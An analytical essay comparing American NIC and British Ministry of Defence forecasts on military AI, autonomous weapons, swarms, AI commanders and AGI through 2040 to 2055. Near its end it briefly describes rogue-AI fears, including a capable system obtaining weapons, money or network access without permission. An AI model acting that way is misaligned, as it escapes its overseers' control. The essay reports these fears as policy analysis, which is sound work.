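| Area | What it covers | What the NIC thought likely or possible by 2040 | Weaknesses it named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connectivity | Finding the enemy, communicating, directing forces | Constant global surveillance, which would favour those searching over those hiding | Enemies will attack the networks that make it work |
| Lethality | The damage that weapons do | Faster and more accurate long-range missiles; perhaps laser weapons | Lasers need a clear line of sight and plenty of electricity |
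| Autonomy | Who, or what, fights and decides | More robots on land and at sea; perhaps weapons that choose their own targets | AI makes mistakes when the input is confusing or unexpected |
| Sustainability | Supplying and supporting forces | Unmanned supply runs; spare parts printed near the front | None |

The NIC discussed AI mainly under autonomy, but AI also has a part in the other areas. It can sort data from thousands of sensors, help a warhead recognise its target, and drive a supply vehicle. The NIC thought the combination of technologies mattered as much as any one of them. For example, a very accurate missile is of little use to an army that can't find targets.

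The software part of the paper describes four ways of fighting with the new equipment, which can overlap:

- A fast offence opens the war with hypersonic and other missiles that hit military and civilian targets almost simultaneously, before the defender can respond.
- A zone defence uses large numbers of small, cheap unmanned systems to protect a country's own territory. These don't need the large fuel tanks that make long-range drones expensive, so small states can afford them.
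- In distributed warfare, an army spreads out its forces because anything large and costly has become too easy to hit.
- Hybrid warfare relies on proxies, hacking, jamming, sabotage and disinformation, often in ways that a government can deny.

The NIC identified a weakness in distributed warfare. Units that are far apart depend on communications, and an enemy that cuts these could turn the force from a network into a "disconnected and broken mosaic". AI might help by letting a drone or a small unit carry on without instructions. The NIC described both the problem and the technology but didn't connect them in the paper. The UK Ministry of Defence made the connection five years later in *Future Operating Environments 2040*.

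The NIC argued that less powerful states and armed groups might adapt faster than great powers because they have less to lose and less old equipment to protect. Its example was Iran, which combined drones and cruise missiles to attack Saudi oil plants in 2019 and briefly stopped more than 5% of world oil production. The NIC thought private military companies might also adopt new technology quickly, since they don't have the bureaucracy and traditions of a national army. It imagined a company renting out robotic weapons, and mercenaries to operate them, to states that didn't want to pay for a modern army.

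*Global Trends 2040* claims that AI will strongly favour the countries that adopt it, but that advantage may not last if a militia can buy much of the same capability. AI could spread to militias and still favour rich countries if it helps those countries most with complicated tasks, such as coordinating a whole campaign, and helps everyone with simple ones, such as guiding a small drone to a target. The NIC suggested a similar split when it wrote that hypersonic weapons might remain with great powers and wealthier states while cheap automated systems spread.

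### Weapons that choose their targets, and software that advises commanders

In *The Future of the Battlefield*, the NIC thought it possible that by 2040 "truly autonomous" lethal weapons would roam the battlefield and select their own targets. Its reasoning was largely political. As the technology improves, some countries may be willing to leave people out of decisions to fire, despite legal and ethical objections. An army could therefore have the technology for years before using it, or use it before it worked properly.

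The judgement is hard to test because it depends heavily on what "truly" means. The Harpy, an Israeli drone from around 1990, can circle over an area, detect an enemy radar and dive into it without anyone approving the attack. It makes its own targeting decision only in a narrow sense, because it looks only for radar signals. The NIC presumably had in mind a machine that could move freely and handle many kinds of targets. But it set no minimum standard, so one reader could say that the forecast came true decades before 2021, while another could say that it would not come true until a robot could serve as an infantryman, perhaps in 2040.

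The paper is clearer about swarms. In 2016, at least a dozen armed drones attacked American special forces during the battle for Mosul, Iraq, dropping grenades and homemade bombs. The NIC called this a small swarm, but pointed out that swarming could involve more than numbers. If twelve drones each have a human pilot and one is shot down, the other eleven pilots may not notice. If the drones communicate with each other, the survivors can take over the lost drone's target or approach from another direction. The NIC described this second kind of swarm, which needs much better software, as a future possibility.

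The NIC also said that AI was already improving existing weapons, for instance by recognising targets for precision warheads, and that it could help people make decisions or act as a "decisionmaking engine itself". China, according to the paper, was pursuing AI for data analysis, war games, training and command decisions. The NIC predicted that by 2040, military decisions derived from AI were likely to draw on satellite data in real time. It assumed that such decisions would be made, but did not specify whether commanders would choose among options prepared by software or the software would choose for them.

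The National Intelligence Council expected AI to make serious mistakes on unfamiliar input. Combat produces a lot of it, including smoke, wreckage, decoys and people behaving unusually. The council said that autonomous weapons overwhelmed by the chaos of battle could shut down, wander off or start attacking their own side.

An army can tolerate cheap drones that shut down, because it can send more, but not many that attack its own troops. A commander who worries about this could restrict autonomous weapons to places with no friendly forces or civilians, such as a stretch of sea. That would bring the task closer to the bounded kind that machine learning handles well. The NIC's list of suitable jobs for unmanned vehicles fits this reasoning. It includes carrying supplies, clearing mines and searching for submarines, but not fighting through a city.

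The NIC described unreliability as a hurdle that AI would have to overcome "to meet its full potential", but didn't estimate how long this would take, which is probably the paper's most important omission. Its phrase "possible by 2040" fits either a quick solution or a slow one. If the problem takes five years to solve, autonomous weapons could be common well before 2040, but if it takes thirty, most armies would have good reason to keep a person involved.

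### Would war become deadlier but no more decisive?

The NIC ended *The Future of the Battlefield* by arguing that future wars between great or medium powers may be "extraordinarily violent from the outset" and yet long and inconclusive.

War may become more violent because missiles and drones are becoming more accurate, reach further and are available to more countries, so distance no longer protects headquarters and airfields far from the front as well as it did. The NIC compared the opening of such a war to Pearl Harbor, where the Japanese crippled the US Pacific battleship fleet and killed more than 2,400 Americans in a morning. It thought new weapons could do comparable harm in minutes.

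Destroying an enemy's forces may not end a war quickly, because the enemy still has to be persuaded to stop. A country that suffers such losses may give up, out of shock or because it has too little left to fight with. It may instead become more determined, as the Americans did in 1941, and try weapons or methods that it would otherwise have avoided. The NIC added that leaders have often started wars believing that some technology or strategy would win them quickly, and that many were wrong. Leaders will have many chances to make the same mistake, because most of the new weapons have never been used in a major war.

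In *Global Trends 2040*, the National Intelligence Council also argued that the most advanced equipment may matter less as a long war between major powers goes on, because each side fires or loses it faster than factories can replace it. For example, an army that starts with 1,000 advanced missiles, uses 50 a day and builds 5 a day would run out in just over three weeks. If its enemy were still fighting, the war would then depend on what both sides could make in quantity.

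"Not necessarily decisive" is a very safe claim because it is compatible with a war that ends in a week and with one that lasts ten years. The useful question is which conditions make a long war more likely. History has examples of both long and short wars. Among the short ones, France fell in six weeks in 1940, and in 1967 Israel destroyed most of the Egyptian air force on the ground in a few hours and won the war in six days. In the autumn of 2020, months before *Global Trends 2040* came out, Azerbaijan used Turkish and Israeli drones to destroy much of the Armenian side's armour and air defences, and won the war over Nagorno-Karabakh in 44 days. The NIC doesn't discuss that war in the paper, although it was the best recent evidence of what drones could do to an army.

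The losing sides in these wars had little time or space to recover. The United States in 1941 had both, as well as the world's largest industrial economy, which Japan couldn't reach. The NIC's comparison with Pearl Harbor has a problem, because the same paper says long-range missiles and cyberattacks will make distant places less safe. If an attacker can hit shipyards and power stations as well as ships, the victim may be just as angry as the Americans were but much less able to rebuild.

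One reasonable reply is that the attacker's factories would be vulnerable too. Cheap drones are also easier to replace than battleships, and small workshops can make them in many places. The NIC's argument therefore seems strongest when both sides are large, have similar technology and can keep producing weapons under attack.

AI could change the second condition. The NIC assumed that new technology would spread, so neither side would keep a big lead for long. If one country had much better AI and could find nearly everything its enemy tried to hide, its opening attack might settle the war. The NIC came close to describing such a case when it wrote that cheaper sensors and better data processing could make submarines more vulnerable to detection by 2040. Yet *Global Trends 2040* counted a survivable second strike, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, among the things that could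 restrain major powers from war. Submarines are the most important means of retaliation because they are so hard to find. The NIC did say that nuclear deterrence would hold only "absent major technological change", but that exception is significant because it expected technological change in submarine detection.

### Do the five scenarios differ in how capable AI becomes?

The last part of *Global Trends 2040* describes five possible worlds. According to the National Intelligence Council's *Executive Summary*, they are based on three questions: how severe the global challenges ahead are, how states and other actors engage with the world, and what states prioritise. None of these questions is about AI or any other technology.

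| Scenario | The world in 2040 | War | Technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renaissance of Democracies | The US and its allies lead a democratic revival | China and Russia build weapons to offset American advantages but avoid direct violence | Rapid breakthroughs; democracies lead in AI and robotics |
| A World Adrift | Major powers ignore international rules, and China dominates Asia | Higher risk, especially in Asia | Fails to solve the main problems |
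| Competitive Coexistence | The US and China trade heavily while competing | Low risk between major powers | Keeps many problems manageable |
| Separate Silos | The world splits into self-sufficient blocs | Large powers avoid fighting each other; small wars and nuclear weapons spread | Innovation declines, but AI helps some states cope |
| Tragedy and Mobilization | The EU and China lead the response to a global famine | Rivalry gives way to more urgent problems | Investment goes into food, climate and health |

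Global Trends 2040 mentions AI in two of its five scenarios. In Renaissance of Democracies, governments, universities and companies in rich democracies coordinate their research on AI and biotechnology after the Covid pandemic. This leads to a decade of breakthroughs and an economic boom. In Separate Silos, AI, new energy technology and 3D printing make it easier for countries to manage without foreign trade. Neither scenario involves AGI, and none of the five describes a war in which AI plays an important part.

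The pace of innovation differs between the five scenarios, but always as a result of politics. Innovation is faster where open societies cooperate and slower where closed blocs lose access to foreign talent. No scenario includes a technical surprise that forces politics to adjust. The reader has to infer any differences in AI capability from who is cooperating with whom.

The series had long put politics ahead of technology. The 2000 edition gave technology its own column in a table comparing four possible worlds. Technology spread quickly in one world, spread slowly in another, and met trade barriers between rival regions in a third. Even in that table, economic conditions and government policy explained most of the differences. One heading in the edition was "People Will Decide". Eight years later, the National Intelligence Council's *Global Trends 2025* stressed that leadership matters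 and that any trend can be changed. The 2021 edition also placed technology among the forces that could be projected with reasonable confidence, so it was natural to look for the main uncertainties elsewhere.

A fourth question, about how capable AI becomes, would have changed some of the scenarios a great deal. In Separate Silos, for example, the large powers avoid direct war, but they might not if one bloc developed AGI. If AI in 2040 is a better version of the narrow systems of 2021, a bloc that can't make advanced computer chips falls behind gradually and has years to respond. A bloc with AGI, however, might do decades of weapons research in a few years, and the others would have a reason to attack before it finished. The NIC had already made a similar argument about hypersonic missiles, warning that leaders might strike first in a crisis for fear of losing their own advanced weapons.

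The decision to leave a scenario about AGI out of Global Trends 2040 can be defended. Five scenarios are already a lot for a busy official to remember, and a fourth question with two possible answers would double them to ten. The report is for policymakers, so it makes sense to concentrate on what policy can affect. Nobody in 2021 could say with any authority when AGI would arrive, and a scenario about it might have made the rest of the report look less serious.

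The second of these points is the weakest. Governments can affect the development of AI, for example through export controls and research funding. The first question in Global Trends was also about the severity of global challenges, much of which is outside any government's control. Global Trends built a whole scenario, Tragedy and Mobilization, around a famine that no government had planned for, caused by warming oceans and failed harvests in the early 2030s. It had already listed runaway AI as an existential risk.

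## What did the UK's Global Strategic Trends say about AI and war before 2022?

British planners gave a date for autonomous machines well before the Americans did. The first edition of GST, published in 2003, said that AI might technically be able to make tactical decisions without people by 2030. In 2021, the NIC thought autonomous weapons might roam the battlefield by 2040. These claims differ slightly, because an army might have a machine that could make such decisions and choose not to use it.

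AI was not among the main themes of the later British editions in 2007 and 2010. It returned in 2014, mostly in relation to robots and jobs, and in 2018 it became one of the Ministry's 16 main concerns. The table leaves out the 2010 edition, which was largely about other things.

| Edition | Main AI term | Main military role | Stated pace | Main worry about machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | Artificial intelligence; remote and autonomous systems | Remotely controlled weapons, then tactical decisions | Remote weapons widespread by 2015; decisions without people technically possible by 2030 | Legal and ethical objections |
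| 2007 | Unmanned platforms | Lethal force without human intervention | Some time before 2036 | Legal and ethical objections |
| 2014 | Unmanned systems; robots | Replacing soldiers | As common by 2045 as computers were in 2014 | Mass unemployment |
| 2018 | Artificial intelligence; automated systems | Combat, command and cyber operations | Might change the nature of war by 2050, or earlier | Unsupervised killing; losing the lead to rivals |

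### From remote control to robots

In 2003 the Ministry of Defence expected advanced armed forces to adopt remotely controlled systems in every environment, and said these were "likely" to be widely armed by 2015. It said AI "may" then allow fully independent tactical decisions by 2030, with "humans out the loop", though it expected lawyers and ethicists to contest this. The 2003 edition gave a percentage range for "likely" but not for "may".

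Global Strategic Trends still expected people to have a large role in war. It predicted that cognitive science would improve the way people work with machines, particularly after 2015, and so speed up human decisions in battle. Its science findings also predicted a legal dispute about autonomous weapons, but its legal findings didn't mention them. The legal findings predicted only pressure to restrict imprecise weapons, blast weapons and directed energy weapons such as lasers.

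The 2003 edition also listed a "widespread autonomous decision making capability" in computers among its unlikely shocks. It apparently considered it plausible that a computer could run a small battle by 2030, but improbable that computers would make decisions throughout society. It is hard to see how the first could happen without the second, because the same edition expected commercial companies to be ahead of military laboratories in information technology. A bank or an airline would probably have had the software before an army did.

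Machines had a smaller part in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Global Strategic Trends 2007-2036* (2007). The report predicted that climate change, globalisation and inequality would dominate the next 30 years, and the special feature in its science chapter was about a scramble for space. It said that unmanned weapons would make it possible to apply lethal force without human intervention, and that this would raise legal and ethical problems. Nanowerk's *UK military think tank provides a grim vision of the future* (2007), a digest of newspaper coverage, began instead with information chips implanted in the brain and electromagnetic pulse weapons. An army commanded by software would have been a fundamental change, and Rear Admiral Chris Parry wrote in the report's foreword that it would be "reckless" to imagine a future that differed fundamentally, rather than incrementally, from the present.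 He admitted that his team might have underestimated long-term change.

The 2010 edition covered the years to 2040, which the Ministry of Defence called a time of "continuing transition". Its main concerns were the climate, population growth, scarce resources, ideology and the shift of power from West to East. Robotics was one topic in its technology chapter. The Royal Air Force was by then flying armed Reaper drones over Afghanistan, with crews in Nevada making every decision to fire. DCDC left discussion of what might come next to a separate 2011 note on unmanned aircraft, which warned that small, unplanned steps could lead to a "Terminator-like reality". A timeline from the UK Ministry of Defence (2016) shows that the programme also produced studies of the Arctic, the South Atlantic, South Asia and Africa, but none of robots or computers.

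Machines became prominent again in GST 5 (2014), under the heading of automation and work. According to the Cabinet Office's summary, *Horizon scanning global strategic trends* (2014), unmanned systems that could carry out complex tasks without an operator's direct involvement were likely to be as common by 2045 as computers were in 2014. Combat came last in a list of their possible uses, after caring, customer service and surgery. The Ministry of Defence thought that some countries might replace large numbers of soldiers with robots by 2045, but that people would very probably remain central to decisions. It worried mainly that mass unemployment caused by robots would lead to unrest.

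The comparison with computers is memorable but vague. In 2014 there were computers in phones, washing machines and missiles, and most of them did very simple jobs. GST 5 could therefore be right about 2045 whether armies had millions of cheap delivery drones or robot infantry. It also described only the end of the trend, which is of limited help to someone who has to buy equipment for use in 2030.

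### Fighting in 2035

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Future Operating Environment 2035* (*FOE 35*, 2015) dealt with part of this problem. This companion to GST 5 looked only 20 years ahead, at the conditions in which British forces would have to fight, and the Ministry meant it to guide decisions about military capability. An engineer designing an armoured vehicle, for example, needs to know whether it will meet one armed drone at a time or a hundred, and whether jamming the radio link to an operator would stop them.

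FOE 35 expected remote and automated systems to spread, including to opponents who accepted fewer legal and ethical limits than Britain. This made human control a more complicated subject than it had been in GST 5. A British rule that a person must approve every attack does not protect British troops from machines whose owners have no such rule. If those machines are also faster, British commanders will come under pressure to relax the rule.

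The UK Ministry of Defence's *Human-Machine Teaming* (2018), published a few months before GST 6, dealt with the Ministry's own use of machines. It placed the integration of people and machines "at the core of future military advantage". The note begins with a remark by Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst, that the winner of the robotics revolution will be whoever works out how best to use the technology, and that inventing it first or having the best version will matter less. The NIC made much the same argument in 2021 with its example of tanks.

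On this view, people have a lasting role because they are good at some things that machines do badly. A pilot might lead several unmanned aircraft that fly in formation and search for radars on their own, while the pilot decides what the group should attack. But this role depends on people outperforming machines. If machines became better at choosing targets too, the case for keeping the pilot would have to rest on law or ethics.

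### AI among the 16 focus areas

GST 6, which the Ministry of Defence published on 2 October 2018, said far more about AI than any earlier edition. Its authors selected 16 "focus areas" with a high potential for profound change to humanity. "Harnessing artificial intelligence" is number one in the key to their chart of impact and uncertainty. However, it comes eleventh in the executive summary, and the key doesn't say that the numbers are a ranking. The other 15 areas were:

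- climate change, demand for resources, and changing populations
- automation and the workforce, technological change, and human enhancement (such as gene editing or artificial limbs)
- inequality, crime and extremism, and unregulated information
- the erosion of state sovereignty, the international system of rules, and the affordability of defence
- competition between states, competition in shared areas such as space and the oceans, and weapons of mass effect

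For AI, the Ministry of Defence recommended that governments help to build public trust in the technology and agree a technical, legal and ethical framework with allies. It also warned that failing to understand what AI can do might give competitors an advantage. Agreeing a framework with a dozen allies takes years, so this aim could easily conflict with keeping up with competitors. The Ministry's most important sentence about human control is in a different focus area, automation and the workforce, where it wrote that "policy, not technology" would decide whether the use of lethal force needs a human in the loop.

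### Machines in combat

The Ministry expected armies to supervise combat machines closely at first, and less closely as they gained confidence in them. In time, countries that could afford to would send machines into danger before people. In a city, a robot might enter a room ahead of the soldiers, clear booby traps and fire its weapons, either on a remote operator's command or automatically. Unmanned submarines might attack any vessel that entered a defined area. Some machines would be cheap, and mass-produced swarms of them could overwhelm defences.

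The report gives no dates for most of these steps. Their order depends on trust, which could grow slowly in peacetime and very quickly in a war that was going badly. The Ministry also wrote that AI and robotics could change warfare as much as radio and aviation had. About three decades passed between the first bombs dropped from an aeroplane, in 1911, and the Blitz. A similar pace would fit the report's horizon of 2050 fairly well, but the Ministry didn't say whether it meant the comparison to cover speed as well as scale.

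British military doctrine in 2017 reserved "autonomous" for systems capable of understanding "higher-level intent and direction", a standard that no weapon of the time came near. GST 6 accordingly describes armed machines that might "automatically engage targets without human intervention" as automated systems, though most other governments would have called them autonomous weapons. The strict definition allowed British officials to say that the country had no intention of developing fully autonomous weapons, while leaving much room for weapons that pick their own targets.

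GST 6 gives arguments on both sides about whether such machines would comply with the laws of war. A soldier at a checkpoint who is tired, frightened and angry may shoot at a car that fails to stop. A robot feels none of this and can wait, because nobody on its side dies if the car contains a bomb. But a robot with a badly written rule, such as firing at anything that crosses a line, would shoot a family whose brakes had failed, and the same would happen at every other checkpoint where that rule was in use. The first argument assumes that the machine can recognise the situation it is in, which was difficult for AI in 2018.

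The Ministry also expected AI to make it harder to hide. For some years the number of devices giving off signals might overwhelm surveillance systems. Later, more powerful computers would probably combine faint traces, such as small changes in air temperature, into a full picture of the battlefield. The oceans might in theory become "virtually transparent", though capable opponents would use decoys and false signals. GST 6 doesn't discuss what transparent oceans would mean for Britain, which carries its entire nuclear deterrent on submarines.

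### Command and cyber operations

In GST 6, AI at first helps commanders make better-informed decisions by searching data and combining information from sensors. The Ministry thought AI would probably come to make some decisions automatically, as ships' missile defences already did.

Global Strategic Trends then described how delegation to AI might spread. Hypersonic missiles, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound, would leave less time to decide how to respond, so some countries might let an AI control their defence against them. Others might then conclude that putting an AI in command of whole operations, with automated ships, aircraft and vehicles, would give them an overwhelming advantage. The NIC made a similar argument about speed three years later, but did not extend it to an AI commander.

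Speed is a good reason to automate missile defence but a much weaker reason to automate the command of a campaign. A missile defence system has one task, a few seconds to do it in, and a fairly clear test of success. A campaign commander has to decide what the war is for, which losses to accept and when to stop, and usually has hours or days to think. The case for an AI commander would have to be that it made better decisions, or that the enemy already had one.

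The Ministry thought a machine might ignore suffering and resort to violence too readily, or it might assess the consequences of war more rationally, because it has no ego or nationalism, and prevent rash decisions. Much would depend on the goal its owners gave it. For example, a president who wants a neighbour's territory could ask an AI what losses to expect from taking it, and an accurate answer of "very few" would make war more likely.

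GST 6 called cyberspace the ideal environment for AI. It said automatic defences could evolve to meet new threats, while automatic attacks constantly looked for weaknesses and invented new ways to exploit them "at lightning speed". The Ministry didn't say whether attackers or defenders would gain more. It suggested that violence might become a smaller part of conflict if the vital battles of future wars took place in cyberspace.

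This was one reason for the report's most radical claim, that by 2050 "or perhaps before" AI might have altered the nature of war. Military writers usually follow Carl von Clausewitz, a Prussian general of the Napoleonic era, in treating the nature of war as constant. Weapons and tactics change, but violence, passion and chance are always present. In a sentence that The Independent quoted in its coverage of the report, the Ministry said it thought robots would reduce the part played by emotion and chance. In the same sentence, however, the Ministry expected people to remain central to decisions, and their passions presumably start wars and keep them going. Civilians attacked by robots would feel as much fear and anger as those attacked by soldiers. Chance would also remain, for example through software errors.

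### Law and arms control

The Ministry of Defence was pessimistic about limiting military AI. Campaigners were already trying to ban autonomous machines that kill, but the ministry doubted that every country would accept a ban, let alone enforce one, because states don't like to give up an advantage in an emerging technology. Negotiators also lacked a clear idea of how armed forces would use AI, so they would struggle to say what a treaty should forbid.

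GST 6 supports this with the history of the Tallinn Manuals, two unofficial studies of how international law applies to cyber warfare. The experts found that states were generally willing to say that they would use a new technology lawfully, but not how they would use it. That makes agreement on the details very difficult. Still, one of the report's 40 strategic implications was that arms control would have to adapt to new weapons, including AI.

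Some of what GST 6 described as future developments had already happened. It said that new legislation would be needed "if artificial intelligence becomes so advanced that it can be used in warfare", but the Pentagon's Project Maven had been using AI to identify objects in drone footage since 2017. GST 6 also predicted that some programmers would refuse to do military work. In June 2018, after thousands of its employees protested, Google announced that it would not renew its Maven contract. The Ministry expected the Chinese and Russian governments to overrule such objections, which could give their countries a significant military advantage.

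### Machines that think for themselves

GST 6 has no detailed account of AGI, but its chapter on the economy describes three stages of AI, the last of which comes closest. In "assisted intelligence", machines help people with tasks, as an aircraft's autopilot does. In "augmented intelligence", which the Ministry expected in the coming decades, people and machines make decisions together. In "autonomous intelligence", machines "think for and act by themselves". The Ministry said many researchers believed this would be possible by 2050.

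The only source for that date is *Our Final Invention: Artificial Intelligence and the End of the Human Era*, a popular book by the documentary maker James Barrat. It argues that machines more intelligent than people could destroy humanity. The Ministry used the date to discuss how much work would be left for people to do.

Barrat's worry does appear briefly in the chapter on conflict. The Ministry wrote that some people feared a rogue AI might exterminate or enslave humanity if anyone gave machines permission to kill. This makes the danger sound like a matter of weapons policy. People who worry about rogue AI generally fear that a sufficiently capable system could obtain weapons, money or network access without permission, in which case a ban on killer robots would help only a little.

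The chapter on the economy also lists the "development of singularity" among events that could disrupt its forecasts. The Ministry didn't explain the term, which usually means a point at which AI improves itself so quickly that nobody can foresee what follows. The term doesn't appear in the military part of GST 6, where the equivalent list in the chapter on conflict mentions only "disruptive technologies".

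Few specialists appear to have checked these passages. GST 6 describes reinforcement learning as a technique modelled loosely on the brain's neurons, but that describes neural networks. Reinforcement learning means learning by trial and error from rewards.

The Ministry made an arithmetic mistake when it projected the pace of computing progress. It noted that a supercomputer of 2017 could do 750,000 times as many calculations per second as one from 1993. If the trend continued, it wrote, the computers of 2050 could be "hundreds of thousands of times" more powerful than those of its own day. But that growth had taken 24 years, and 2050 was 33 years away. Nine more years at the same rate would multiply the result by about 160, giving a factor of more than 100 million. The Ministry seems to have projected only 24 years of growth. The physical limits of microchips don't explain the difference,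 because it mentioned them separately as a reason why progress might be slower still.

### AI in the four future worlds

The four future worlds in GST 6 differ in whether power stays with states or spreads to companies, cities and other groups, and in whether these actors cooperate or compete.

In the world where states cooperate, business drives rapid innovation, and there is little reason to turn civilian technology into weapons. Where companies and cities share power and cooperate, technology also advances quickly. The market for arms is small, but international law lags behind what companies could build. Where rival blocs of states compete, researchers concentrate on security and pay less attention to ethics, and some blocs invest in automated systems to gain the effect of a larger army. In the fourth world, where everyone competes, progress is fast but uneven. States, companies and criminal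 groups make weapons out of whatever they can, and nobody keeps to arms control treaties.

The Ministry assumed that technology would develop more slowly in the world of rival blocs, because they would share less knowledge. This is debatable. The Cold War cut most scientific contact between the two blocs, but it also led governments to fund space rockets, satellites and the computer network that became the internet. A bloc that feared losing an AI race might spend enough to make up for the lost cooperation.

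As in *Global Trends 2040*, the worlds differ in who controls AI and how carefully they use it, and politics determines how capable it becomes. "Autonomous intelligence" doesn't arrive early in any of them. If it did, the differences between the worlds might matter much more. Governments in the first world could at least try to agree on rules for it, but in the fourth, a criminal group might have it and no government would be strong enough to take it away.

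In the fourth world, there is so much violence that security has become a major employer. The Ministry therefore expected strong resistance to autonomous systems in defence from guards and soldiers who wanted to keep their jobs.

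## What changed in British assessments after 2022?

British planners changed their view of war within about two years of the invasion of Ukraine, but took longer to change their view of AI. By September 2024, when GST 7 came out, they were writing about factories, stockpiles and the possibility of a war between major powers. On advanced AI, GST 7 was if anything more cautious than the 2018 edition, although ChatGPT had been available for 22 months. FOEs 2040, published 18 months after GST 7, stated that superintelligence is feasible by 2040.

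| Subject | GST 6 (2018) | GST 7 (2024) | FOEs 2040 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| War between major states | Many people expected rivalry to stay below armed conflict | Plausible, with worldwide effects | A long war involving NATO could set the context for everything else |
| Mass | Cheap swarms might overwhelm defences | Factories and stockpiles help to deter attack | Cheap systems may defeat expensive ones |
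| Most advanced AI | Machines that think and act for themselves, possible by 2050 | AGI "at a very early stage" | Superintelligence feasible by 2040 |
| Human control | Policy will decide, not technology | Legal and ethical concerns will affect what states buy | May shrink to starting the process |
| Pace | AI might change the nature of war by 2050 or sooner | Military transitions mostly gradual | Both revolutionary and evolutionary |

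The comparison is partly unfair because GST 7 covers the whole world to 2055 in nearly 450 pages, while FOEs 2040, written by a different team, covers the conditions for fighting in under 50. A document about fighting would be expected to discuss autonomous weapons in more detail. But that doesn't explain the difference on AGI, because GST 7 has a whole chapter on technology and looks 15 years further ahead, which gives AGI more time to arrive.

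FOEs 2040 also takes much from GST 7, including all six drivers and an almost verbatim sentence about power spreading beyond the major states. Its paragraph on superintelligence has no counterpart in GST 7's chapters on technology and conflict, and was added between 2024 and 2026.

### AI in GST 7

The main passage on AI in GST 7 is less than four pages long and mostly about civilian life, including personalised advertising, film dubbing, museum exhibits and digital copies of dead actors. GST 7 says the number of devices that run AI on board, with little or no need for an internet connection, could triple by 2030. This matters in war because a drone with its own AI can keep going when an enemy jams its radio link, but the examples in GST 7 are smart clothing, contact lenses and health apps.

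The firmest forecast was that AI was "likely" to surpass people on "image-based tasks by 2030", with no indication of which tasks. If this referred to sorting photographs into a thousand categories, the forecast was nine years out of date when it appeared, because software had passed the usual human benchmark in 2015. The forecast was much bolder if it referred to understanding a crowded street well enough to drive a lorry down it.

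GST 7 also said that generative AI able to "self-code or self-develop" was "not an implausible development" in the longer term. Programmers had already been using AI assistants such as GitHub Copilot to write code since 2021. An AI that develops itself would be far more important, and could lead to the "singularity" that GST 6 had listed among possible disruptions. The first consequence of self-coding AI that GST 7 described was that it could revolutionise computer games, and it then discussed virtual holidays in space.

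AGI comes up in a different chapter, on cyberspace, which describes the "vision" of it as still at a very early stage. But the chapter forecasts that people will make more use of AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on someone's behalf.

GST 7 does warn about AI, but only briefly. It says that AI is lowering the barriers to making biological weapons, and that advances in AI could cause "new disruptive shocks". Near the end, it adds that an "unrestricted and competitive approach" to developing AI could create risks with far-reaching global consequences, and suggests that rival powers might build trust by cooperating on safety. It doesn't explain what those risks are, so defence planners wouldn't know what to prepare for.

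### How old were the sources?

The AI passage in GST 7 has 24 footnotes, which cite 25 sources. Twenty of the sources predate the release of ChatGPT, and the other five are from 2023. The newest is a university press release about AI and elections, published in October 2023, eleven months before GST 7.

Eleven of the sources are academic papers or book chapters, but few of them measure what AI can do. The sentence about virtual space holidays cites a paper on tourism during the Covid pandemic, and the one about jobs in virtual worlds cites a study of virtual offices. The other 14 are mostly magazine articles, websites, and reports by consultancies and research centres. None is a technical report from a company that builds large language models. The closest is a 2018 report on malicious uses of AI, which had several co-authors from OpenAI.

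The forecast about images has particularly weak support. Its footnote cites a July 2023 news article about reasoning, headlined "GPT-3 Matches College Undergraduates". GPT-3 was a text-only model from 2020, and OpenAI had released its much stronger successor, GPT-4, four months before the article appeared. Similarly, the cyberspace chapter cites a market forecast from November 2021 to support its claim that AI deployment was "still limited".

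In a report about 2055, a three-year-old paper on ageing populations is about as good as a new one, whereas in AI three years is longer than the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4. Large reports take a long time to write and clear, and the GST 7 team had finished most of its research by 2023. But other chapters cite articles from spring 2024, so the text was still being edited then. Even so, GST 7 calls Google's chatbot Bard, seven months after Google renamed it Gemini.

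In November 2023 the British government hosted the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration warning of possible "catastrophic" harm from the most capable models. The AI passage in GST 7 doesn't mention the summit.

### War in GST 7

According to the chapter on conflict, which is much more up to date, events since 2022 had shown that deterrence depends partly on mass and production capacity, meaning the size of an army and its stockpiles and its ability to replace losses faster than the enemy. It notes that Russia doubled its defence budget in 2023 and converted other parts of its economy to war production, and that globalisation had left many countries' factories abroad. The caption to a photograph of a reconnaissance drone made in Cyprus for Ukraine calls rapid mass production "a defining feature of the war".

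GST 7 argued that some governments may have to automate their armed forces whether they like it or not, because populations in much of the developed world will stop growing or shrink and armies will struggle to find recruits. GST 6 had relied more on speed, arguing that people would be too slow to defend against hypersonic missiles. The two arguments lead to different machines. Robots that make up for a shortage of recruits can drive lorries, guard depots and watch borders while an officer stays in charge of every shot, but a machine built to react faster than people has to fire without waiting for an officer's decision.

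Based on American and Chinese research budgets for 2023, the assessment projected that mass-produced drones, AI to help commanders make decisions, and automated and autonomous systems would become more common by 2055. It said the choice between machines and soldiers would depend on cost, on how many deaths a society would accept, and on law and ethics. It didn't discuss whether a person should be in, on or out of the loop.

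They concluded that military transitions "are likely to be gradual", because equipment takes so long to develop and buy and because money is short. In brackets, they made an exception for "when major combat operations force more rapid change". This is a very large exception for a report that treats full-scale war as plausible. Ukraine and Russia had been redesigning drones in weeks under this kind of pressure. The conclusion is really a forecast about peacetime procurement, and gives little indication of how fast AI itself will improve or how fast an army that was losing a war would adopt it.

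The chapter deals with AI largely as a source of confusion. The authors expected that it would let almost anyone gather and analyse intelligence, which would reduce the advantage of governments over armed groups, and that it would produce fake images and videos nobody could distinguish from real ones. They warned of a new "fog and friction", the traditional military terms for uncertainty and for the small things that go wrong in war. For example, a general who receives a video of enemy tanks in a town now has to ask whether the tanks were ever there, as well as whether they have since moved, which used to be the main question.

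### Five future worlds with the same AI

GST 7 describes five pathways from the present to a future world order. Each has a short story, a list of signs to watch for and a page or less of analysis.

| Pathway | What happens | What happens to technology |
|---|---|---|
| Existential threats bring states together | Climate damage, a deadly pandemic and other dangers lead to a new system of cooperation | States agree on global regulation and share knowledge |
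| The current system endures | A resurgent US and its allies preserve existing institutions | Open societies attract partners by sharing technology |
| Changing spheres of influence | China builds a Eurasian bloc that grows into a new order | China takes the lead in setting standards |
| Competition leads to conflict | Trade breaks down and a regional war does worldwide damage | New weapons of mass effect spread, and states put more weapons in space |
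| Instability leads to a networked order | States slowly fail, and companies, cities and criminal groups take over their functions | A network of companies takes the lead in regulation |

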